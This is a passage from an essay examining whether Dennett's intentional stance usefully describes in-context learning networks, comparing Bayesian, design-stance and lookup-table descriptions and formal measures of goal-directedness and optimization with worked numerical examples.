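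The rival description, from the design stance, is that the learner fits the examples. To compare the two descriptions in the running example, we can assume that the training labels had random noise with variance 1. Two versions of the rational learner differ only in their training data. One was trained on values of w drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 4, and the other only on w = 1 and w = 4, equally often. Both are then given a context whose examples fit w = 2 exactly.

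| Examples in the context | Best fit to the examples | Rational learner, normal prior | Rational learner, w is 1 or 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 2 | 1.60 | 1.55 |
| (1, 2), (2, 4) | 2 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| (1, 2), (2, 4), (3, 6) | 2 | 1.96 | 1.00 |

With the normal prior, the estimate is Σxᵢyᵢ / (Σxᵢ² + 0.25), where 0.25 is the noise variance divided by the prior variance. It starts too low and approaches 2. In the last column, the first example leaves a probability of about 82% for w = 1 and 18% for w = 4, so the estimate is 1.55. The second example nearly rules out w = 4, and the estimate falls to 1. More evidence for w = 2 has therefore moved the estimate further from 2, the opposite of what someone would predict if they knew only that the learner "fits the examples".

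The attributed desire also affects the prediction. If the learner in the last column minimized absolute error instead, its best answer after one example at x = 1 would be the median of its beliefs, which is 1, rather than their average, 1.55. Attributing a goal to the learner therefore helps predict its answer, while attributing one to the lectern doesn't help predict what the lectern will do.

But a well-informed user of the design stance can match the middle column. "Ridge regression with a penalty of 0.25" gives the same predictions and is just as short. The intentional description has the advantage of giving the 0.25 in advance, from facts about training, while someone who only studies the network has to measure it. This advantage shrinks if a user of the design stance may also assume that training found the best predictor for its data, because the same calculation then follows without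 any mention of belief.

The outputs also don't fully determine the learner's belief. A prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.25 have the same ratio as variances of 4 and 1, so they give the same estimates. We could say that the learner expects flatter lines and cleaner labels, or steeper lines and noisier labels. Dennett allows for a stronger indeterminacy, in which two interpretations of one person can predict different actions in some cases but have equally good records overall, and there need be no deeper fact about which is right.

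The rational description of the gradient descender fails when the step size is too large for the example. After two layers with a step size of ½, the descender turns the example (1, 2) into w = 1.5. A rational learner with a penalty of ⅓ gives the same answer, since 2 / (1 + ⅓) = 1.5, so a search that stopped early looks like a cautious belief. With the single example (2, 4), the rational learner gives 8 / (4 + ⅓), or about 1.85, but the descender moves w from 0 to 4 and back to 0. No sensible belief explains that answer. To predict it, we have to return to the design stance and look at the step size.

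### How well the description predicts trained networks

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained Agents Implement Bayes-Optimal Agents*, trained recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one input to the next, on prediction problems and bandit problems. In a bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. The tasks were simple enough to calculate the ideal answers, and the trained networks behaved much like the ideal Bayesian learner. Mikulik and colleagues also looked for a translation between the internal states of the two systems, and found that one system could approximately simulate the other. Dennett's account does not require this second result, because he treats whether there is a matching pattern inside the head as a separate empirical question.

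Bayesian inference could also explain why training on ordinary text leads to in-context learning. Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that a language model has to infer a document's hidden topic or "concept" to continue it coherently. Given a prompt of examples, it infers the concept they share. They proved that this works under certain conditions when the training text comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models (random processes with an unobserved state), even though a list of examples does not look like a training document. They then built a synthetic dataset of 1,000 documents, about 10 million tokens, from five concepts. Transformers and recurrent networks trained on it learned in context, while models trained on a single concept did not, which supports the view that a learner needs several possible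 tasks to choose among. But the models were also sensitive to the order of the examples and sometimes did better with no examples than with a few, so the ideal Bayesian learner only partly predicted their behavior.

A network that does better than its training experience justifies is harder to describe as rational. In *Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on linear regression problems in eight dimensions and varied the number of distinct rules in training. With few rules, the networks behaved like the learner in the last column of the table above, as if the training rules were the only possible ones, and failed on new rules. Past a threshold in the low tens of thousands of rules, they behaved like ridge regression and solved new problems nearly as well as possible.

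In the title, "non-Bayesian" means not Bayesian with respect to the training distribution. An ideal learner that knew the finite list of training rules would keep using it, even if the list had tens of thousands of rules. Above the threshold, the networks gave up some accuracy on the training distribution and acted as though any rule were possible. A defender of the rational description can reply that the networks had a Gaussian prior all along. But if we choose the prior after seeing the results, we repeat the mistake with the lectern. The defender needs an independent reason to expect one prior with few rules and another with many.

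*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes a network's output as a weighted average of two Bayesian predictors, one with the list of training tasks as its prior and one with the broader distribution behind the list. Each predictor's weight in the average depends on how well it fits the training data and how complex it is. A long list of tasks is complex to store, so the predictor with the broader prior gets more weight until training has gone on long enough for the list's better fit to outweigh the added complexity. If the two were weighted equally, a network given (1, 2) and (2, 4) would output 1.45, halfway between their estimates of 1.90 and 1.00. Wurgaft and colleagues report that this framework predicts transformers' outputs almost perfectly throughout training, without access to the transformers' own weights. They also derived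 and confirmed a new prediction that the time before a network switches from generalizing to memorizing grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks.

This is the best evidence that the rational description captures a real pattern in Dennett's sense. The description is short and has few fitted parameters, yet it predicts many outputs, including failures as well as successes. The Markov-chain networks of Gibson, Cui and Reddy showed the same two regimes, each produced by a different circuit, so a purely mechanistic description would have to change when a network moves from one regime to the other. But much of the rationality in Wurgaft and colleagues' account belongs to training, which trades off fit against complexity over many thousands of updates. In context, the network applies whatever mixture training produced.

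All of these networks were small, and their designers knew exactly which training tasks they had used. Nobody can write down the prior of a large language model. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, therefore tested for the martingale property, which holds for a Bayesian learner whatever its prior. If the examples are independent draws from one unknown source, the learner's predictions should not drift in any direction when it continues the sequence with its own samples.

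For example, a Bayesian learner that starts with every coin bias equally likely, and then sees three heads in four flips, gives heads a probability of 2/3. One more head would raise this to 5/7, and a tail would lower it to 4/7. Weighted by the probabilities of heads and tails, these new values average 2/3. A network that moved from 2/3 to 0.8 after heads and 0.5 after tails would average 0.70, so its estimate would drift upwards with no new information from outside.

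Falck and colleagues found violations of the martingale property in language models, and uncertainty that did not shrink with more data in the way Bayesian learning requires. They conclude that this falsifies the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. Shen and colleagues found that LLaMA-7B's answers depend on the order of its examples, which is also evidence against the hypothesis because the order of independent draws should not affect a Bayesian learner's answers.

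The results refute the hypothesis that these models are exact Bayesian learners that treat the examples as independent draws, but they don't refute every Bayesian description. A language model's next-token probabilities always combine into a probability distribution over whole texts, so we can always describe the model as believing in that distribution and updating accordingly. Order matters in most writing, so a model trained on writing would not be irrational to treat a list of examples as ordered. But if we adjust the belief we attribute to the model to fit every deviation, describing that belief takes as long as listing what the model does, and we can no longer use it to predict anything.

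Dennett's account tolerates a good deal of error, so the martingale results do not settle whether the intentional stance is useful for language models. That depends on whether an approximate Bayesian description still predicts their behavior with less effort than rival descriptions do, which a test for exact agreement cannot show. The stance is fairly clearly useful for small regression networks, where it predicts more than "it fits the examples" does and performs about as well as a detailed design description.

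The goal that the intentional stance attributes to in-context learners is still close to a thermostat's. Nothing ties the learner's w to slopes, prices or anything else in the world, and the network would work the same way if we connected it to any other problem with the same form. Its only way to pursue accuracy is to output a number. Within a single network, one routine explains every output, so the intentional description fails the stricter condition that it unify cases the mechanistic description leaves separate.

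The intentional stance is more useful for describing what different networks have in common. Dennett imagines Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he orders some shares, but who miss that many other movements would have placed the same order. Someone who knew only the circuits of each regression network would similarly miss that a network running gradient descent with suitable steps, one computing a closed-form solution, and perhaps a recurrent network all do the same thing because it minimizes error on their training tasks.

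### Block's lookup machine

If a system's behavior is all that matters, a lookup table with the right entries should also count as having a goal. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, published the same year as *True Believers*, used such a table to argue against defining intelligence behaviorally, as the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever the other party types in a conversation. Block imagines programmers who write down every possible conversation of up to an hour in which one side's replies are sensible, and a machine that stores the list. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and prints the next line. After each new sentence, it repeats the process, matching the whole conversation so far.

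The machine has this capacity, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". Any wit in its replies belongs to the programmers who thought of them. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Block concludes that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism.

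Block argues that the machine only has to be logically possible to be a counterexample, even if nobody could build it, because the behavioral definition is a claim about what intelligence means. He roughly estimates that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words. That makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible hour-long conversations of 100 sentences, far more than the number of particles in the universe.

Dennett's position in *True Believers* suggests a different use for these numbers, as evidence about internal processing. He argues that his criterion seems shallow but severely limits what a real believer can be like inside. As we demand more varied behavior from a system, the number of cases grows so fast that no finite device can handle them one by one. The brain is finite and fast, so it must rely on compact principles that generate new responses. On this view, rich behavior is strong evidence of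 rich processing, and we can judge by behavior in any case we will ever meet. *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), a blog post about the paper "There can be no Turing-Test–passing memorizing machines", offers a similar defense of behavioral tests.

Block anticipates that someone might add a ban on explosive search to the definition, and replies that doing so concedes his point, since the ban concerns internal processing. This reply works against a change to the definition, but not against Dennett, who leaves the definition alone and uses the explosion only as evidence that the counterexample won't turn up. Dennett's criterion, taken literally, therefore still counts the impossible machine as a believer. *Behaviorism and psychologism* avoids this consequence by arguing that the machine's linguistic behavior, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

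If each input and label is a single number with ten possible values, a lookup table for contexts with one pair and a query needs 1,000 entries, which is practical. For ten pairs, it needs 10²¹. The prompts of Garg and colleagues have 40 examples with 20-dimensional inputs, so a table would need 10⁸⁶⁰ entries if each coordinate and label could take ten values. Their network's accuracy on new prompts therefore rules out a table of this kind, without any need to inspect the network's internals.

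The lookup table in the running example has no answer for the query 3, whereas a rational learner would answer 6, or slightly less if it allowed for noise. The intentional stance therefore fails to predict the table's behavior, so even without Block's argument, Dennett has no reason to credit the table with the belief or the goal.

A complete table for the 1,000-entry version of the task holds the right answer for every context and query. It is small enough to build, so Dennett can't dismiss it by appealing to combinatorial explosion. The rational description predicts all of the table's outputs and is shorter than the table itself. By Dennett's criterion, the table therefore has the same belief and goal as the closed-form solver, though in a task this narrow neither amounts to more than a thermostat's. Someone who finds this absurd has a reason to care about mechanism. But Block rules out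 only one kind of processing, and he insists that Martians with minds quite different from ours could still be intelligent. His argument therefore excludes the table but not the closed-form solver, and it doesn't support the 2019 definition's requirement of an internal search.

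## Can the intentional stance be made into a test that some systems fail?

Dennett's standard for ascribing a goal to a system is that doing so helps predict what the system does, but he doesn't say how much it must help. Several researchers have tried to turn the standard into a calculation. The first obstacle is that some utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, fits any behavior. One that rewards only what the system actually does will always fit, as it did for the brick. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that, whatever an agent has done, it could have a utility function that ranks that history above every other. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches around, which still maximizes something.

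This triviality problem came up in a debate about whether advanced AI systems will pursue goals. According to "coherence arguments", an agent does best by giving consistent values to the things it cares about and maximizing their expected sum. The AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that this doesn't make its behavior goal-directed. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reconstructs his argument from two premises, that any behavior maximizes some utility function and that not all behavior is goal-directed. The comment accepts the argument as technically sound, but holds that it misses a connection between coherence and goals. A useful test therefore has to require more than that some utility function fits the behavior.

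### Nine right choices out of ten

Suppose a learner chooses between two arms, left and right, and its context shows which one gives more reward. Each arm is the better one half the time. The learner picks the better arm in nine of ten rounds. Is this evidence that it has the goal "reward"?

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the intentional stance into a comparison between two kinds of description. A device description maps inputs directly to outputs. An agent description names a utility function and predicts that the system will take the best action under that function, with some rate of error. Each kind starts with a probability of one half, and Bayes' rule then raises the probability of whichever kind better predicted the observed behavior. The trivial objective therefore supports an agent description only if it predicts the behavior better than a device description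 does.

If we model the system as an agent that wants reward and succeeds 90% of the time, the ten choices have a probability of 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 0.039. If we model it as a device that flips a coin, they have a probability of 1/1,024, or about 0.001. The odds are therefore about 40 to 1 for the agent model. But if we model it as a device that copies the arm favored by the context, with the same 10% error rate, the probability is also 0.039. The choices therefore don't favor the agent model over the copying model, and further rounds won't either, however many there are.

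The 90% in this calculation came from looking at the results. Orseau and colleagues avoid this by averaging over all possible error rates. For a single goal and two actions, the average for nine successes in ten is 1/110, which reduces the lead over the coin to about 9 to 1. Their devices also have unknown error rates, and in their experiments a device has a separate habit for each context. The calculation averages over all the habits the device might have. For the two arms, with five rounds in each context and the one mistake in either one, this gives a probability of 1/180.

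| Agent description | Device description | Odds, agent to device |
|---|---|---|
| Wants reward, 90% accurate | Flips a coin | 40 to 1 |
| Wants reward, 90% accurate | Copies the favored arm, 90% accurate | 1 to 1 |
| Wants reward, accuracy unknown | Flips a coin | 9 to 1 |
| Wants reward, accuracy unknown | Has a separate habit for each context | 1.6 to 1 |
| Wants reward, "left" or "right", accuracy unknown | Has a separate habit for each context | 1 to 1.7 |

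In the last row, the agent might have any of three goals, with equal prior probability. Two of them predict the choices badly, and the prior probability assigned to them turns the agent's narrow win into a narrow loss. With more data, the result reverses again. After 100 rounds with 90 successes, split evenly between the contexts, the agent with three possible goals leads by about 2.2 to 1, because a single goal implies the same error rate in both contexts, while the device has to learn two separate habits. This advantage of the intentional description is real, but it exists only because the class of devices left out "copy the favored arm, with one error rate for both contexts", and it disappears if we add that device.

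### Which rivals should count?

Orseau and colleagues tested their method on a simulated object moving around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. An agent would be trying to reach one of the balloons, while a device would react only to its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. When the object ran in circles for 25 steps, the method strongly favored the device description. When the object went straight to the magenta balloon, the method favored the agent description by about 940 to 1. It also favored the agent description when the object took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of the 36 it needed, because a purely reactive device was unlikely to get there at all.

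In another trial, the object headed for one balloon, then turned and went to another. The agent description won by a huge margin if agents were allowed to change goals, but would have lost by a similar margin if they had to keep a single goal throughout. For random movement, the method gave "device" a 92% probability, although neither description predicted the moves well. The method only compares the two classes it is given, so a high probability for one doesn't show that it is a good description.

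Orseau and colleagues point out a difficulty with admitting every computable device and giving shorter programs a higher prior probability, which might otherwise avoid the need to choose rivals. One of those programs is an interpreter that takes any agent description and computes what the agent would do. Any agent can therefore be redescribed as a device by adding the interpreter, whose length is fixed. If the interpreter takes 20 bits, for example, the agent description can never be favored over the device description by more than a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million, however long we watch.

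A prior that also penalizes computing time weakens this effect, because it counts the time a device spends planning. But it doesn't count the planning in the agent description, so almost everything might be classified as an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by penalizing the length of the goal twice, so that a 10-bit goal has a prior weight of 2⁻²⁰ instead of 2⁻¹⁰. Nothing in Dennett's account implies that two is the right factor. Orseau and colleagues accept that the answer depends on the observer, and even consider a prior that reflects the observer's computing power and background knowledge. Dennett also thinks that the best stance depends on how much effort a prediction takes, but he holds that how well the intentional strategy works is an objective fact.

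Orseau and colleagues explain in a footnote that they ignore the design stance, which is the most important rival to the intentional stance for in-context learners. Their example of a reactive system that invites the intentional stance is the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which can play at a high level without looking ahead. A mechanical description of it would consist mostly of a long list of weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short. If the only alternative to a goal were a list of weights, a trained transformer would also count as an agent. But for small regression networks, ridge regression is an equally short alternative. Nobody knows of a comparably short rule for the AlphaGo network. Calling a network an agent may therefore partly reflect how little we understand about it, and the verdict could change when someone finds the algorithm.

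### Which goals should count?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better than chance a goal predicts a system's choices, instead of comparing the goal-based explanation with a device-based one. They start by choosing a utility function. For each level of expected utility the system could achieve, they find the most random policy that achieves it, so that the model assumes nothing about the system beyond its goal and competence. The score, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, is the average log probability that the best-predicting of these policies gives to the system's actual choices, minus the average log probability under uniformly random guessing.

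With two arms and the goal "reward", the most random policies are simply those that pick the better arm with some probability q, whichever arm it is. For a learner that is right 90% of the time, the best fit is q = 0.9, so the score in bits is

0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 − log₂ ½ = 1 − 0.47 = 0.53.

This is 1 minus the entropy of the probabilities (0.9, 0.1), where entropy measures the remaining uncertainty about whether the learner will be right. MacDermott and colleagues calculate a score of 0.19 in natural-log units (0.28 bits) for a similar case, a mouse that heads for a piece of cheese 80% of the time. A mouse that always headed for the cheese would score 1 bit.

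The 0.53 bits per round correspond to the earlier odds, since ten rounds make 5.3 bits and 2 to the power of 5.3 is about 40. The measure is thus equivalent to a contest in which the only device is a fair coin. This makes the score simple to calculate but unable to distinguish wanting reward from copying the favored arm.

A learner's score depends strongly on which goal is tested. A learner that always chooses left is right half the time, so the best fit for the goal "reward" is q = 0.5 and the learner scores 0. For the goal "left", the best policy predicts every choice with certainty, so the same learner scores 1 bit, the highest possible. The learner that is right 90% of the time scores 0 for "left", because it chooses each arm equally often.

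If we allow every utility function over contexts and choices, we also let the trivial objective back in. The highest score any goal can give is then 1 bit minus the remaining uncertainty about the choice given the context. That is 0.53 bits for the 90% learner and 1 bit for both "always left" and a lookup table of arbitrary but fixed answers. The score then measures only how predictable the learner is, not what it is for. MacDermott and colleagues note that every deterministic policy has maximal goal-directedness with respect to its own actions if the class of utility functions is rich enough, so scoring a language model on the text it outputs would not be very insightful.

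Their remedy is to define goals only over variables that exclude the system's actions, such as where the mouse ends up. They also mention the alternative of penalizing complicated utility functions. Excluding actions removes the goal "left", but if pressing the left arm also turns on a lamp, "the lamp is on" is a permissible goal and "always left" scores 1 bit for it. Ruling out the lamp as irrelevant would require a judgment of our own that is not part of the measure.

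The opposite mistake is to leave out the variable that matters. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a low score may only mean that nobody measured the system's real target. They also prove that a system can't have a positive score for something it doesn't influence. An in-context learner that predicts labels doesn't affect the examples that follow, so its score for any goal defined only over those examples must be 0. It can have a positive score only if the variables include something that depends on its output, such as its prediction error.

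With that variable included, the measure applies to the learners in the running example. Suppose w is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 5, the context is the pair (1, w), and the query x is 1 or 3 with equal probability. The learner may output any whole number from 0 to 15, and the goal is to give the correct answer, wx. The closed-form solver, a gradient descender with enough layers, and a complete lookup table are always right, so each scores log₂ 16 = 4 bits. The copier is right at x = 1 and wrong at x = 3, so it scores about 1.05 bits. However, it scores 4 bits for the goal "repeat the nearest label".

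A fairly high score also doesn't guarantee that the learner is trying to succeed. A learner that picks the *worse* arm 90% of the time scores 0.53 bits for "reward", because the definition also admits policies that do worse than chance. MacDermott and colleagues defend this as a measure of how unlikely the performance is to be an accident. They suggest that anyone who wants to count such systems as negatively goal-directed can multiply the score by −1.

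The score depends on the test conditions too. If the left arm were the better one in 70% of rounds, "always left" would score 0.12 bits for "reward", although the learner would be the same. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one early difference leads them into different situations. They suggest that testing a system under interventions might distinguish true goals from those that happen to fit in only one setting.

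Their experiments in CliffWorld, a small grid in which an agent has to reach a goal while avoiding a cliff, show a related effect. For optimal policies, the score for the environment's own reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9 (in natural-log units) as the goal region grew from one square to four, because more policies succeed at an easier task. When they searched for the utility function with the highest score, the result stayed between 32 and 36. The policies always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the real one predicted them better. An observer who relied on the best-scoring utility function would therefore attribute to the policies a goal that nobody had set. The search results are lower bounds, because the search can get stuck before it finds the best function. For the one-square goal, it returned 34.3, less than the real reward's score of 37.8.

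### Does the inside have to fit?

Both of these proposals use only predictions to judge a system. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, instead assume that we know how the system's internal state changes, and ask whether we can consistently interpret its internal states as beliefs. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a decision problem in which the agent can't see the state of the world and has to infer it from observations. An interpretation consists of a POMDP, including its rewards, and a map from each internal state to a probability distribution over states of the world. After each input, the new internal state must map to exactly the belief that Bayes' rule gives, and each output must be optimal given the current belief.

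The first condition comes from *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021), which leaves out goals and actions. One example is a machine that counts how often each of two observations has occurred, and its counts can serve as beliefs about the bias of a coin. Another machine stores only the difference between the counts, and we can interpret it as inferring which of two particular biases the coin has.

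We can easily turn this second machine into an in-context learner for the two arms. Suppose each example in the context contains a report that one arm is better, and the reports are 80% reliable. The machine stores n, the number of reports for left minus the number for right. By Bayes' rule, each report for left multiplies the odds that left is better by 4, so the odds are 4ⁿ. With n = 2, the machine's state stands for a belief of 94% that left is better. If the machine chooses left when n is positive and right when n is negative, it meets both conditions for the goal "reward". But other interpretations also fit. If we assume that the reports are 70% reliable, n = 2 stands for a belief of 84%, and the interpretation is still consistent because the best choice is the same.

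An interpretation has to be coherent to pass the test, but the beliefs it attributes to the system can be false. Suppose a learner remembers only the latest report and follows it. We can't coherently interpret it as believing that the better arm is fixed, because it ends in the same state after "left, left, right" as after "right, right, right", and Bayes' rule prescribes different beliefs in the two cases. The interpretation becomes coherent if we take the learner to believe that the better arm is redrawn before every report, even if the better arm is in fact fixed.

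Some systems do fail, though not the ones we might expect. If the 90% learner makes its mistakes at random, the same context can lead it either to a state in which it chooses left or to one in which it chooses right. Any two states that can follow from the same state and input must represent the same belief, so both choices must be optimal for that belief. The learner therefore counts as rational only if it is indifferent between the arms. "Always left" passes because it is consistent with wanting reward and being certain that left is better.

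| Learner | Score for "reward" (bits) | Score for "left" (bits) | Exactly consistent with wanting reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the better arm | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Picks the better arm 90% of the time, errs at random | 0.53 | 0 | No |
| Always picks left | 0 | 1 | Yes, if certain that left is better |
| Flips a coin | 0 | 0 | No |

The two methods disagree about the two learners in the middle, and the exact test looks worse in both cases. It rejects a learner that plainly responds to reward and accepts one that ignores reward. As Biehl and Virgo acknowledge, their definition requires exact Bayesian updating and leaves approximate inference out of scope, which explains the rejection. A real language model would almost certainly fail the exact test for any realistic set of beliefs, given the violations of Bayesian updating described earlier.

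The triviality problem returns if we allow unrealistic beliefs. For any deterministic machine, we can invent a hidden world that changes in step with the machine's own state and rewards only the output the machine actually produces. If we interpret each internal state as certainty about the matching state of that world, both conditions hold automatically. A transformer that always gives its most probable answer is deterministic, so it has such an interpretation. Even with a more sensible hidden world, the first condition is easy for transformers to meet. They keep activations for every earlier token, so as long as these distinguish different contexts, we can assign each context whatever belief Bayes' rule prescribes. The condition is harder for recurrent networks to meet because they compress the past into a fixed amount of memory.

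### Why optimality alone cannot separate agents from the rest

McGregor and colleagues make this weakness precise. They describe a system only by its external behavior, meaning the probability of each output after any history of inputs and outputs. They pair this behavior with a "teleo-environment", an imagined environment with a success signal that the system need not be able to see. The system is optimal if no other behavior gives a higher probability of at least one success. A teleo-environment thus represents both what the system believes and what it wants.

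A system's beliefs and goals can be hard to separate. Suppose one of two arms is the winner, and a learner wants to pick it at least once in two tries, with no feedback. The learner believes there is a 90% chance that the left arm is the winner. It should pick left first and right second, which guarantees a success. The second try matters only if the first one failed, and in that case the winner is right. An observer who looked only at the second choice might conclude that the learner believes right is better. McGregor and colleagues show that an optimal system can always be described as using Bayes' rule to update its beliefs on both what it has observed and the assumption that it hasn't succeeded yet. They call this value-laden filtering. Here, that assumption lowers the probability the learner is said to assign to left from 90% to 0 without any new evidence.

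Every system is optimal for some teleo-environment, for instance one in which success is impossible and all behavior is equally good. McGregor and colleagues therefore ask when a given behavior is the *only* optimum for some teleo-environment, so that we could predict exactly what the system does from its goal and beliefs. They prove that this is possible for all deterministic systems and no others. For a deterministic system, there is always a teleo-environment in which any single departure from its actual behavior makes success impossible. "Always left" passes this stricter test, and so does a lookup table of arbitrary answers.

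A random system fails because its behavior is a mixture of deterministic policies. The 90% learner has two possible contexts, so it is equivalent to a system that follows the context with probability 0.81, does the opposite with probability 0.01, and always chooses left or always chooses right with probability 0.09 each. This mixture is optimal only if all four policies are equally good, which they can't be if the goal is reward.

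McGregor and colleagues call the theorem "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and present it as a challenge to the approach of Orseau and colleagues. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), questions whether agents and non-agents can be told apart this way, even in principle. This goes too far as an objection to *Agents and Devices*, where the result depends on prior probabilities and not on whether an agent description exists. The contrived environment that punishes every departure from a system's behavior is just a list of that behavior, and a prior that favors short descriptions would give it very little weight. The theorem does show that optimality alone cannot separate agents from non-agents, so a test needs something else, such as that prior or a restriction on goals. McGregor and colleagues say that their framework lacks Dennett's idea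 that the intentional stance is more productive for some systems than for others.

They suspect that the missing element is bounded rationality, which judges a system only against others with the same limits. In a simplified, all-or-nothing version of the absent-minded driver problem, a driver succeeds only by taking the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether one has already gone by. Always exiting and never exiting both fail. The best policy for a driver without memory is to exit at random with a probability of one half, which succeeds a quarter of the time. Similarly, the 90% learner is the best reward-seeker among learners that can't avoid a 10% error rate in each context. We would need independent evidence for this limit, such as noise in the learner's mechanism, to avoid choosing the limit to fit the behavior.

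### Rounds in which the goal and the rule disagree

The agent and the copier behaved identically in the original rounds, so telling them apart requires rounds in which they would choose differently. Suppose the context shows that the left arm has paid out once in one try and the right arm 15 times in 20. The learner gets a single choice, so it has no reason to explore. A copier that follows the higher average picks the left arm (100% against 75%). A reward-seeking agent that starts by treating every payout rate as equally likely estimates the probability of a payout as 2/3 for the left arm and 16/22, or about 0.73, for the right, so it picks the right arm. If a learner picks the right arm in nine of ten such rounds, and both models have an error rate of 10%, the odds for the agent over the copier are 9⁸ to 1, or about 43 million to 1.

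This is strong evidence against that copier, but a supporter of the device description can switch to a better rule, which adds 1 to each arm's wins and 2 to its tries, then chooses the arm with the higher ratio. The new rule matches the reward-seeker in every round of this kind because it is the same calculation, written without the words "belief" and "goal". The two descriptions are about the same length, so a prior based on length hardly favors either.

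## Does an in-context learner converge on a target despite disturbance?

The tests so far compare a learner's outputs with those predicted from a goal. Another kind of test is to disturb a system while it is running. If someone removes a wall from a half-built house overnight, the builders rebuild it the next day and still finish the house. Moving one of the balls rolling around a billiard table, by contrast, changes the arrangement in which they come to rest. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) bases a definition of optimization on this difference.

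On this definition, an optimizing system has a small set of target configurations and a larger set of starting configurations, called the basin of attraction. The system tends to move from anywhere in the basin towards the target set, even when something disturbs it on the way. The system includes everything involved, such as the builders, their materials and the site. Flint does not ask which part is the optimizer, and thinks the question often has no answer.

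A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley counts as an optimizing system because it recovers from a push, but a weak one because it cannot get past a barrier. A satellite does not count, because after a push it stays in its new orbit. Water in a capped bottle stays inside, but it does not count either, because the target set is no smaller than the basin and a molecule outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in.

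### A program that recovers from an overwritten variable

Flint's main computational example is a program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent. The program holds an estimate x, which starts at 1, and repeatedly moves it down the slope of (x² − 2)². If someone overwrites x while the program is running, the next step starts from the new value, and the estimate still ends at √2. In most programs, overwriting a variable has no effect, causes a crash, or makes the answer wrong.

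The basin is smaller than Flint suggests when he describes it as every number that the computer can store in x. His code uses a step size of 0.001, so each step multiplies x by 1 − 0.004(x² − 2). If x is overwritten with 3, the estimate still converges to √2. Overwriting it with −1 sends the estimate to −√2. Overwriting it with 20 does the same, because the next step overshoots to about −11.8. At 0 the slope is zero and the program stops there. From 100 the estimate grows without limit. The program is still an optimizing system, with a basin that includes every number between 0 and about 15.9.

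Flint proposes three measures of such systems. Robustness is how many kinds of disturbance the system can absorb, and how large they can be. Duality is how clearly we can separate the part that does the optimizing from the part it works on. A robot moving a vase is clearly separate from the vase, and the system copes much better with a push to the vase than with a fault in the robot's memory. A tree has no such division. Retargetability is whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target and leave it equally robust. Changing a few memory cells can make the robot take the vase somewhere else, but no comparable change makes a ball roll to a different point in its valley. Vika and Kumar, in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, define robustness and retargetability for the grid of cells that Dennett used as an example, and think this approach would probably work in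 most settings where a system is part of its environment.

Flint's essay doesn't discuss in-context learners, but it lists a feed-forward network that identifies faces as an AI system that is not an optimizing system. Flint gives no argument for this, but one reason is that nothing in the network's design tends to restore an activation if someone changes it. A transformer's forward pass is also feed-forward, but this reasoning may not cover every in-context learner. If each layer takes a gradient step, the stack of layers does the same work as the loop in the square-root program, and we have to check whether it also recovers from a disturbance.

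### Adding 1 in the middle of a forward pass

In the running example, the context holds the pair (1, 2), the query is x = 1, and the step size is ½. An ordinary gradient loop stores w and repeats w ← w + ½(2 − w), so after two steps w is 1.5. If we add 1 to w, the loop continues from 2.5 to 2.25, 2.125 and 2.0625, and approaches 2. The loop passes Flint's test in the same way as the square-root program.

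The transformer construction of von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues gives the same predictions as this loop when nobody interferes, but it does not store w. It stores the example's remaining error, e, and a query slot whose negative is the prediction, p. The effect of a disturbance follows from a short derivation. With these numbers, each layer makes two changes, both calculated from the old value of e:

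p ← p + ½e

e ← e − ½e

Each layer adds to p whatever it removes from e, so the total p + e stays the same. It starts at 0 + 2 = 2. Since e shrinks towards 0, p approaches the total. We can therefore find where p will end up after a disturbance by adding the values of p and e just after it. After two layers, p is 1.5 and e is 0.5.

| Change after two layers | Prediction p | Error e | Final prediction |
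|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Add 1 to the prediction | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Add 1 to the error | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Add 1 to the prediction, subtract 1 from the error | 2.5 | −0.5 | 2 |

Adding 1 to the prediction p alone has a permanent effect, because no later layer uses p to calculate anything and so none can correct it. Adding 1 to the error also moves the final answer to 3. The network then has an implied w of 1.5 and an error of 1.5, exactly the values it would have if the label were 3, so the remaining layers fit that label.

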